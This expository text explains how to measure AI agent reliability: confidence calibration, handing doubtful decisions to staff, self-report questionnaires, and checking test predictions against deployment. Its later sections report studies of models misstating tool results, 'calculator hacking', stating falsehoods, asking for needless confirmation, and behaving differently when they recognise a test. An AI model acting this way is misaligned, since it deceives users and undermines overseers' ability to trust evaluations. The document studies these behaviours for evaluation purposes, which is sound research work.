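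Suppose the agent decides 94% of requests correctly and reports 94% confidence on every one. Its calibration error is zero, but a reviewer could not use its confidence to choose which decisions to check. Every pair of decisions is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5 if each tie counts as half. The formula published by Rabanser and colleagues counts only pairs in which the correct decision had strictly higher confidence, so it would give this agent 0.

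The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct decision counts as 1 and an error as 0, so lower is better. For an agent that always reports 94%, it is

0.94 × (0.94 − 1)² + 0.06 × (0.94 − 0)² = 0.056

The score rewards honest reporting. If the chance of being right is 50%, reporting 50% gives an expected score of 0.25, while reporting 90% gives a worse expected score of 0.41. Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules.

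The table compares three ways in which the same refund agent, with the same 6% error rate, could report its confidence:

| What the agent reports | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% on every request | 0 | 0.50 | 0.056 |
| 98%, 85% or 60%, as above | 0.016 | 0.71 | 0.050 |
| Its true chance on each request (100%, 50% or 0%) | 0 | 0.99 | 0.020 |

The second agent is worse calibrated than the first but far more useful. The Brier score barely reflects this, because a low error rate makes every agent's score look good. The score needs a benchmark, and the natural one is p(1 − p), which an agent would get by reporting the overall success rate p every time. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability, which would give the agent that always reports 94% a score of 0.94 out of 1.

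Real models can also be well calibrated without good discrimination. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) estimated coding agents' chance of success from the probabilities the models assigned to their own output. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on Python tasks, the calibration error was 0.002, but the AUROC was 0.52. The agent succeeded on 35.6% of the tasks, and its Brier score of 0.230 was almost the same as the score from answering "35.6%" every time.

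### Overconfident agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Fresh copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success:

- Before the attempt, a copy saw only the task and the existing code.
- During it, a copy read the record of the run after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
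- Afterwards, a copy reviewed the finished change to the code.
- In a variant of the last review, the instructions were to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

None of the copies could run the tests. The table gives the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets:

| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
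| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, so each set of estimates was worse than using the model's actual success rate for every task, which would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23. The errors also leaned towards overconfidence. Of the estimates for failed attempts, 62% were at least 70%, whereas only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 30%.

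Part of the gap may come from the benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent looks overconfident when it solves a task but a wrong answer key marks it as failed. When they removed the faulty airline tasks from τ-bench, calibration improved more than any other aspect of reliability. OpenAI has estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. In an extreme case, 30 of the 100 tasks would be broken, and each model would have solved all 30 but failed the tests. The true success rates would then be 65%, 52% and 57%, while the models' estimates after the work were 73%, 77% and 61%. Claude's overconfidence would almost disappear, while Gemini's would still be large.

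For all three models, estimates made before the attempt had a slightly higher AUROC than those made after it, even though they were based on less information. With 100 tasks, none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the copy that had seen only the task gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution needed the exact name of a setting in a browser engine. The copy that reviewed the finished code found it sensible and gave 82%, but the code failed.

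Estimates made during the run were no better for spotting failures early. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% after a quarter of the steps to 17% after three quarters, which was below its success rate, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. GPT's AUROC stayed close to 0.5 throughout, and only Gemini's improved, from 0.49 to 0.64. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found a similar weakness on long tasks. Average confidence was 77% at the halfway point, but only 31% of runs went on to succeed. By the end, confidence had fallen to 65% and the calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34. Stopping runs because the agent's confidence is low halfway through would therefore end many that were going to succeed and let many others continue that were going to fail.

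Agents are also overconfident outside coding. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) asked GPT-5.1 agents for their confidence at each step of online shopping, simulated household chores and tasks on copies of real websites. It tested three versions of the agent's set-up on five benchmarks, with about 100 tasks for each of the 15 combinations. The agents were overconfident in every combination, with calibration errors ranging from 0.24 to 0.66. At an error of 0.66, a reader would do better to ignore the stated confidence.

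### Asking the agent to look for bugs

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered all three models' estimates. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, because the reviewer took almost twice as many steps.

Sometimes the extra work uncovered the actual fault. In one task, a one-line change was supposed to make a book identifier appear in a library catalogue's search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer thought the change looked sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs followed the data further, found that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

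But lower estimates are not necessarily better informed. The new instructions lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on successful attempts and 12 points on failed ones, so GPT became more pessimistic overall but no better at telling the two apart. Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary estimates to 0.01, much lower than the bug search did. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed attempts and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. That would be an improvement in telling failures from successes, but with so few successes it could still be due to chance.

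Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. With enough labelled decisions, the shop can learn that "98%" from its agent means 96.7% and adjust the number. This correction keeps the decisions in the same order of confidence, or at most turns some of them into ties. It cannot separate a correct decision from a wrong one if the agent gave both the same confidence. After the correction, GPT's estimates would all be fairly close to 35%, because the original ones contained so little information about which attempts had failed.

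Asking more models does not easily solve the problem. Before the attempts, all three models predicted the same result, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Having one model review another's work did not remove the overconfidence either. In a small test on 25 tasks, all the average ratings were too high. GPT rated its own code 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

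### Progress in calibration and discrimination

Agents seem to be getting better at judging their own work. In the Princeton study of 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task. Many of the older models were poorly calibrated, and recent ones were noticeably better. Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks, even as the tasks became more complex. The study includes newer models than Kaddour and colleagues tested, so the gaps of 34 to 55 points they found between agents' post-task estimates and actual results may already overstate the problem for current agents.

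Discrimination has improved less consistently. It generally rose on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but it did not rise noticeably on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Calibration can improve without any gain in self-knowledge, simply because the agent succeeds more often. An agent that always reports 95% confidence has a calibration error of 0.35 when it succeeds on 60% of tasks and 0.10 when it succeeds on 85%. It is unclear how much of the measured improvement in calibration comes from higher accuracy. The τ-bench result is more encouraging for a shop that wants to find errors, because refunds resemble τ-bench's tasks more than GAIA's.

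Most of these models reported their confidence without any special training for it, and training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method in which a model attempts the same tasks many times and states its confidence at every step. A proper scoring rule then rewards it for confidence that matches how the attempt ended. This requires no extra labelling, since this form of training already records which attempts succeed. The paper reports that a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of success across several environments. This contrasts with the results for untrained confidence in *Last Step Matters* and suggests that agents' early estimates need not be weak. However, the method needs tasks whose outcome a program can check, which rules out cases such as a refund request with conflicting evidence.

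### Handing over doubtful decisions

Confidence is most useful for deciding which cases a person should see. The shop sets a threshold, lets the agent decide every request above it, and sends the rest to staff. If the threshold is 90% for the 1,000 decisions in the earlier table, staff get the 114 requests at 85% confidence and the 50 at 60%, or 16.4% of the total. The agent decides the remaining 836 and gets 28 wrong, or 3.3%.

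| Threshold | Share handed over | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6.0% |
| 80% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 16.4% | 3.3% |

Staff would see 32 of the 60 errors by looking at about one request in six, compared with about 10 if they chose the requests at random. The agent would have decided 132 of the 164 requests they looked at correctly anyway. Staff also make mistakes. If they get 5% of these requests wrong, they add about 8 errors, and the shop ends up with 36 wrong decisions per 1,000 instead of 60.

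A threshold can't catch the 20 deadline errors without handing over every request, because all 20 have the highest confidence. Repeated runs miss them too. If the shop corrects the instruction about the 30 days, only 8 errors remain among the 836 requests, and the error rate drops to 1.0%. The shop therefore needs both a threshold and a search for systematic errors, because they catch different errors.

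The shop should choose the threshold on one set of labelled decisions and measure the remaining error rate on another, because the threshold that looks best on a sample partly reflects luck. Even with 28 errors in 836 fresh decisions, the 95% interval around the 3.3% error rate runs from about 2% to 5%. Conformal methods can give a threshold a formal guarantee, but only under certain conditions. The shop must also repeat the measurement when the agent changes, since a new version's "90%" may correspond to a different error rate.

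Asking an agent for its confidence can affect its decisions. Matsnev compared agents that stated and explained their confidence at every step, agents that could also see their earlier answers about confidence, and agents that additionally judged how clear the user's request was. Across five models and five benchmarks, their success rates were 28.6%, 27.8% and 27.0%. In some of the third version's failed runs, the agent had spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on what to do. With roughly 2,500 runs per version, the 1.6-point drop could be due to chance. But the confidence question is part of the agent's instructions, and therefore of its configuration, so the shop should measure the error rate with the question included.

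A single number also doesn't show why the agent is unsure. A refund request may be difficult because the evidence conflicts, or because the customer hasn't said which of two lamps is broken. Staff should see the request if the evidence conflicts, but the agent can resolve the question about the lamps by asking the customer. In Matsnev's method, the agent reports both its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about what the user wants, and it must ask the user when that uncertainty reaches 0.5.

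To test this, Matsnev removed a necessary detail from half the tasks in two benchmarks. On the household benchmark, GPT-5.1 asked for clarification in 48% of the incomplete tasks, and 94% of its questions were about incomplete tasks. On the shopping benchmark, it asked in only 11% of the incomplete tasks, and just 27% of its questions were about them, a smaller share than if it had asked at random. Some other models did much better on the shopping benchmark. GLM-4.7, for example, asked in 83% of the incomplete tasks, and 69% of its questions were about them. Averaged over five models, the method beat both versions that asked for a single number. The shop would have to test whether it works for a given agent and a given kind of request.

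### Signals from the run and the model's internal states

The length of a run is a simpler signal of failure than the agent's stated confidence. In one analysis, Matsnev multiplied together the agent's confidence at each step and got AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96 on the household tasks. Replacing the agent's numbers with random ones gave 0.92 to 0.94, and using only the number of steps gave 0.96 to 0.99. Multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so the score mostly measured length, and long runs usually failed. Length was of little use on the tasks with copies of real websites. Before paying for a sophisticated confidence score, the shop could check whether it predicts failure better than a count of the agent's steps.

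Another option is to examine the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes while it processes text. These may contain information that never reaches the output. Mammen and colleagues built two predictors of success from them. One averages the internal states at the ends of the agent's actions and estimates the chance of success from that average. The other measures how much the internal state changes between steps. The researchers trained both on runs with known results and tested them on runs not used in training.

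They used three models on three kinds of task: commands for an operating system, database queries and short Python programs. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over these nine combinations:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Overall probability of the output | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| Observable course of the run | 0.58 to 0.80 |
| Changes in the internal state | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Internal state at the agent's actions | 0.65 to 0.84 |

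In all nine combinations, one of the internal predictors had the highest AUROC and the best Brier score. This is good evidence that the internal states contain information about success that the output probabilities do not. The advantage in calibration was less clear, since an internal predictor had the lowest calibration error in only three of the nine.

The comparison leaves out the agent's own stated confidence, so it does not show directly that internal signals are better than asking the agent. The AUROCs look higher than those Kaddour and colleagues reported, but the models and tasks were different. The three models were small (about 7 to 14 billion parameters), and no run lasted more than ten turns. Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each predictor on the same kind of task, so its performance on unfamiliar tasks is unknown.

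The main obstacle for most businesses is access, because commercial providers usually show customers only a model's output. The shop would have to run an open model itself or rely on its provider to offer such a predictor. Training the predictor would also require labelled runs. If it learned from real results, it could pick up the deadline errors, even though the agent is confident in those cases. But anyone reading the same labels would notice that requests near the deadline kept going wrong, and could correct the instruction.

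### Questionnaires about behaviour

Asking an agent about its general tendencies would take less work than any of these methods. A shop might ask several models whether they tend to follow rules strictly, and choose the one with the most reassuring answers. Psychologists use such questionnaires to predict how people behave, and several research groups have tried them on language models.

The questionnaires were designed for people, so their questions might be the wrong ones for models. To rule this out, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) used 300 new questions about the habits of language models, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every question 30 times. A statistical analysis grouped the answers into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness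 (refusing unclear requests and being cautious), boldness and verbosity.

Contreras then collected 2,500 answers from the same models to ordinary user requests. Three LLM judges rated all of them on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship:

| Trait | Questionnaire and human ratings | LLM judges and human ratings |
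|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and LLM judges broadly agreed on how the models differed, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly reflected those differences. Noise in the human ratings explains only a little of this, since correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 would still have been possible despite the noise. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

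Verbosity was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is about 70% of the highest value possible given the noise, though with only 25 models the interval still includes zero. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer answers, so their self-reports seem to reflect something closer to a habit of adding unrequested material.

The questionnaire was extremely reliable in the narrow sense that models gave nearly the same answers each time and the five traits reappeared when Contreras analysed the two halves of the data separately. But the answers did not match the models' behaviour. The form of the question also mattered, because direct statements and short scenarios about the same habits ranked the models in unrelated orders.

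Replacing people with LLM judges in this kind of check is risky. On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. A developer who used only LLM judges would have concluded that the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. This finding is tentative, because the difference between the two correlations was only just significant in a single test.

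Answers about sensitive subjects can be misleading in a particular direction. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, and compared the scores with related tasks:

- For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes.
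- For racism, they recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were otherwise identical.
- For moral values, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

The tests seemed reasonably sound. Most models answered reworded questions about as consistently as people do, and scores for sexism and racism were moderately correlated (0.47), as they are in humans. Models were less consistent when the order of the answer options was reversed, and one small model then gave the same answer to only 19% of the questions on sexism.

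The models' scores on the three tests did not match their behaviour. For moral values, the correlations between scores and behaviour were weak or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that scored better tended to show more bias in the task. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to appear less racist on the test but recommend neighbourhoods less equally. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt question about women or Black people triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. They used only one task for each trait, and results from another task might have matched the test better.

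### When self-descriptions predict behaviour

Broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Questions about a person's intentions in a specific situation predict their actions much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (June 2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues at Caltech, the University of Illinois and Cambridge examined whether the same is true of language models. They tested 11 models on risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy (giving in to other people's opinions), honesty about confidence, and implicit bias in sorting words. Before each task, the models answered questions about their attitudes and intentions in that task, or a standard personality questionnaire.

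The comparison differs from the one by Contreras, who asked whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others are more cautious. Kocielnik and colleagues varied the instructions and settings of each model about 54 times, and checked whether its behaviour changed along with its answers. They did this with the questions and the task in one conversation, and again in separate conversations:

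| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Specific questions can predict an agent's behaviour even when general ones fail to. In the same conversation, answers to specific questions had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks, which is within the range found in people. The personality questionnaire predicted almost nothing on those tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07.

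The second column is closer to real use, because a shop would question the agent once and then let it handle new requests in new conversations. For honesty, most of the correlation remained, although Kocielnik and colleagues call this result provisional because they could not run one of their usual checks on it. For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared. The models still described themselves in much the same way, but they behaved differently once their earlier answers were no longer in the conversation. The sycophancy correlation in the shared conversation was therefore largely an effect of the questions themselves.

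The most stable result was for implicit bias, where the correlation was negative. In both set-ups, models that declared a stronger intention to sort without bias went on to give more stereotyped answers. Anyone who took these declarations at face value would therefore choose the wrong model, though a dependable negative correlation can still be useful for prediction once it has been measured.

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-descriptions and behaviour in separate conversations (0.65 and 0.66). Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models a detailed character to play made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but it did not restore the link with behaviour in any of the other nine models. An agent with a carefully written persona may therefore describe itself consistently and still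 not act as it describes.

This is a reason for the shop to ask the refund agent narrow questions rather than broad ones. "Do you apply rules carefully?" would reveal little. "From which date do you count the 30 days?" might expose the deadline error in a minute, and staff would know from a wrong answer which instruction to correct. A right answer would be less conclusive, because an agent can state a rule correctly in one conversation and misapply it in the next. The shop would still have to run a few requests from close to the deadline and check the decisions.

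## Checking measured error rates against real outcomes

Even if a test has sound cases, a correct answer key and an accurate scorer, its error rate may not hold once the agent deals with real customers. How well a test's results predict outcomes in real use is called its predictive validity. The shop can only establish this by making a prediction, releasing the agent and comparing the prediction with what happens.

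### Recording a prediction

Suppose the shop is about to release a new version of the refund agent, with a newer model and an instruction to count the 30 days from delivery. Before the release, it writes down:

- the agent configuration and the population of requests that the prediction covers
- the predicted error rate for each kind of request
- the outcome it will measure, and how long it will wait for that outcome
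- a simple rival prediction, for example that nothing will change.

The shop has to do this before the results are in, because afterwards someone can usually find a month or a measure that makes the test look good. It needs the rival prediction because an accurate prediction can still be useless. If error rates hardly ever change, repeating last month's figure will also come close to the truth.

After the release, staff check a random sample of live decisions, using only what the agent could have known at the time. These are the (invented) results per 1,000 requests:

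| Kind of request | Errors, old version | Predicted, new version | Observed, new version | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Conflicting evidence | 40 | 30 | 45 | 1.5 |
| Near the deadline | 20 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| All | 60 | 33 | 50 | 1.5 |

The error factor is the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller, so predicting half the true rate counts as badly as predicting double. The shop can compare the columns in three ways:

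- **Rank order.** The prediction correctly put conflicting evidence first but swapped the other two. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is 0.5. Rank order matters most when choosing between agents or deciding which kind of error to work on.
- **Direction of change.** The shop correctly expected fewer deadline errors and more errors on straightforward requests, but it was wrong about conflicting evidence. Direction matters for deciding whether to release an update.
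- **Ratio.** The total was off by a factor of 1.5. The ratio matters when the shop has promised to stay below a limit or has to budget for losses.

The rival prediction of 60 errors was off by a factor of only 1.2, so the shop would have predicted the total better without its test. But the rival prediction for deadline errors was off by a factor of 20. With only 1,000 checked decisions, the difference between one deadline error and two could easily be chance, so the shop should check more decisions before it relies much on the rows with few errors.

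### How noise hides validity

A company that supplies refund agents to many shops could test every agent, record each shop's losses over the following months, and calculate the correlation between the agents' measured error rates and the losses. Even if the test is good, chance will lower this correlation, because the test contains a limited number of cases and losses depend partly on how many fraudsters happen to target each shop.

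The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between the agents. The company can estimate it by testing each agent on two separate samples of cases and correlating the results, and by doing the same with losses in odd and even weeks. The correlation it can expect to observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome)

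With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the expected observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.38. Someone who saw only the 0.38 might wrongly dismiss the test. With 20 agents, the 95% interval would run from about −0.08 to 0.70, so the company could not rule out that the test was worthless.

If luck is independent from month to month, observing the agents for four times as long raises the reliability of the outcome from 0.5 to 0.8 and the observed correlation from 0.38 to 0.48.

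The company can also reverse the formula to correct for noise. It has to make its choices with the noisy test, so it should correct only for noise in the outcome, which gives 0.38 / √0.5 = 0.54. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.8 × 0.5) instead recovers 0.6, the correlation that a test without noise would have. If the reliabilities are rough estimates, the corrected value is rough too and can exceed 1.

Correlations also shrink when the agents are similar. A company that releases only agents with good test results can't observe how the others would have done. If scores among the released agents vary half as much as among all agents, a correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.35. Selection also biases the ratio of predicted to observed errors. Some of the chosen agents did well on the test partly by luck, so their real error rates will on average be higher than predicted. The company can avoid this bias by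 testing the chosen agents again on new cases and using those results as the prediction.

### A test of human decisions

Psychologists have compared people's scores on decision-making tests with what happens to them in life. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave a battery of seven tasks to 360 adults. One task tests whether people make the same choice when the wording stresses losses instead of gains. Another tests whether they give up a bad plan after spending money on it, and a third tests whether their confidence matches their accuracy. The battery measures what people do, unlike a personality questionnaire. When participants repeated the tasks, their scores were much more stable on some than on others.

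The participants also reported which bad outcomes on a list they had experienced, from bounced cheques to a night in jail. Those with better scores reported fewer, with a correlation of about 0.3. The link remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background.

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in outcomes. It is weak partly because bad luck also leads to bounced cheques, and because people forget or conceal things. But the outcomes came before the test, so the study did not strictly predict them. Spending a night in jail, for example, may change how someone makes decisions afterwards. Tests of AI agents can avoid this problem, because a company can test an agent before it deals with customers.

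### Choosing an outcome and waiting for it

An outcome that is easy to record may not be the one that matters. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. It used cost to the insurer as a measure of medical need, and as a result enrolled too few Black patients. A shop that judged its refund agent by how little money it paid out would make a similar mistake, because an agent that refused every refund would score best.

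The safest way for the shop to check its measured error rate is to have staff make a fresh check of the agent's live decisions, because this measures judgement errors directly. Data on losses and complaints costs less to collect and shows how the errors affect the business, but using it raises four difficulties.

**Delay.** Suppose half of all complaints about wrong refusals arrive within 30 days. A month after the release, the shop has had 30 days to hear about the oldest decisions and one day to hear about the newest. Many complaints haven't arrived yet, so the new version looks better than it is. The shop can correct for this by following every decision for the same length of time and leaving out those too recent to have been followed that long. By then it may have replaced the agent, but the result still shows how far to trust the test it will use on the next version.

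**Luck.** Good and bad luck largely even out over thousands of decisions, but not over the dozen largest refunds of the year.

A measured error rate is too low when some errors go undiscovered. A shop may later discover a fraud that its AI agent approved, but it learns of a wrong refusal only if the customer complains. Suppose that, out of 10,000 requests, the agent wrongly approves 200 and wrongly refuses 400. If the shop discovers all the wrong approvals but only a quarter of the wrongly refused customers complain, it counts 300 errors, or 3%, although the true rate is 6%. To correct this, staff can recheck a random tenth of all refusals. They should find about 40 wrong ones, which implies about 400 in total.

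If a reviewer corrects most errors before any money moves, the losses depend on both the agent and the reviewer. The shop should therefore record the agent's decision before anyone changes it. It should not count every correction as an agent error, because reviewers make mistakes too.

In medicine, patient outcomes can reveal failures that earlier tests missed. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research on the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in internal validation, but when researchers compared its alerts with what happened to patients, they found that it had missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of cases, so catching 33% was better than chance but far from what a hospital needs. Medical outcomes can also make a correct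 warning look like a false alarm, because an early warning can lead to treatment that prevents the illness.

Forecasts of world events avoid most of these difficulties. In *ForecastBench* (2024), Karger and colleagues asked language models and people for the probabilities of events that had not yet happened, so the answers could not leak into the test. The forecasters could not influence the events either. Everyone received a Brier score once the events had resolved. Expert human forecasters did better than the best model at the time, though models have changed a great deal since. A single forecast can look good or bad by luck, so such a test needs many questions, and the forecasts can't be scored until the events resolve.

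### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to predict how often a new model will misbehave before its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe the method, Deployment Simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
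2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Let a language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of flagged replies is the prediction.
5. After the release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

Traditional safety tests use prompts that people wrote or selected to be difficult. These tests show how a model responds to difficult requests, but not how often it receives them. A random sample of real conversations does show this, because difficult requests are as common in the sample as in actual use.

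The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonest or evasive conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model has not done. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. The main test was GPT-5.4, whose behaviour they predicted from conversations with GPT-5.2. A selection of the results, per 100,000 replies:

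| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool did or returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Stating things it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

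In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

### How accurate the predictions were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5 across all the models studied. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means a prediction of either 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

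Williams and colleagues checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of change in harmful-content categories whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, over three releases. It was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses concerned extremist content, for which it had produced a rate of 0.0% for every model and so could not show a direction. The simulation was right in all three. Because there were only 13 cases and the same categories recur from one release to the next, the true difference in accuracy could be considerably smaller or larger.

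The method did less well against the simplest baseline, which assumes the new model will behave like the old one. With the published rates for GPT-5.4, this baseline also has a median error factor of about 1.5. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

In the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's prediction was closer than the old rate in 8. This comparison favours the simulation, because a prediction of no change is wrong by at least that factor in all of these categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be. Still, a developer mainly wants warning of large changes. The simulation predicted almost exactly the tripling of misstatements about tools, which a developer could not have predicted from the old rate.

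How much weight the predictions deserve also depends on when they were registered. The researchers filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new predictions on 20 April, one day before they looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods. The advantage over challenging prompts had a p-value of 0.13 in the first version, 0.006 in the second and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say that the last figure does not count as confirmation. The first set, the only one filed before the release, did not significantly beat either rival.

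Comparing predictions with outcomes tests whether simulated conversations resemble real ones, but not whether the grader is right. The same language model graded both, so if it tends to overlook a kind of misbehaviour, the predicted and observed rates would both be too low and would still agree.

To find the source of the prediction errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 reply again in users' real conversations with it. The model and the users were the same, so any difference from its real record had to come from the simulation. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since removed that mismatch.

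The shop can use the same check before it releases a new version of the agent. It runs the current agent on last month's requests in the test environment and compares the error rate with the one staff found in live use. If the two rates differ, the test environment needs repair, because predictions about the new version would be off for the same reason.

Real rates also drift while the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the rate for a typical category varied more from week to week while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this drift may come from changes to the model's instructions. Whatever the cause, recent conversations are a better basis for prediction than old ones, and comparing one week before a release with one week after it can be misleading.

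Finally, the method cannot reliably detect rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit for its experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages has a 37% chance of containing no cases. A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million, so OpenAI continues to use adversarial tests for such risks.

### Models that recognise a test

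An agent that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in the two, in which case its test results predict little about its real work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that models have become more likely to make this distinction. A test may understate a model's error rate if the model behaves well because it expects someone to be watching. It may overstate the rate if the model takes a forbidden step because it believes that nothing is real, as may have happened in AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra.

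Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2. They gave complete records of its work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched its reasoning for thoughts about how someone might check or grade it:

| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
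| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests of cheating | 100% | 76% |

The simulated conversations were almost indistinguishable from real use. This is strong evidence that replaying real conversations removes the obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

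A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. The copies identified almost all the mathematics problems as tests, but GPT-5.2 rarely thought about oversight while solving them, and the correct answers are the same whether or not it is being tested. The tests of scheming and cheating are more worrying, because they measure behaviour that a model might change if it thought someone was watching.

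Real use can also look like a test to a model. In a forum thread about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one person replied that tool errors and unexpected file changes make a model suspicious in both tests and real use.

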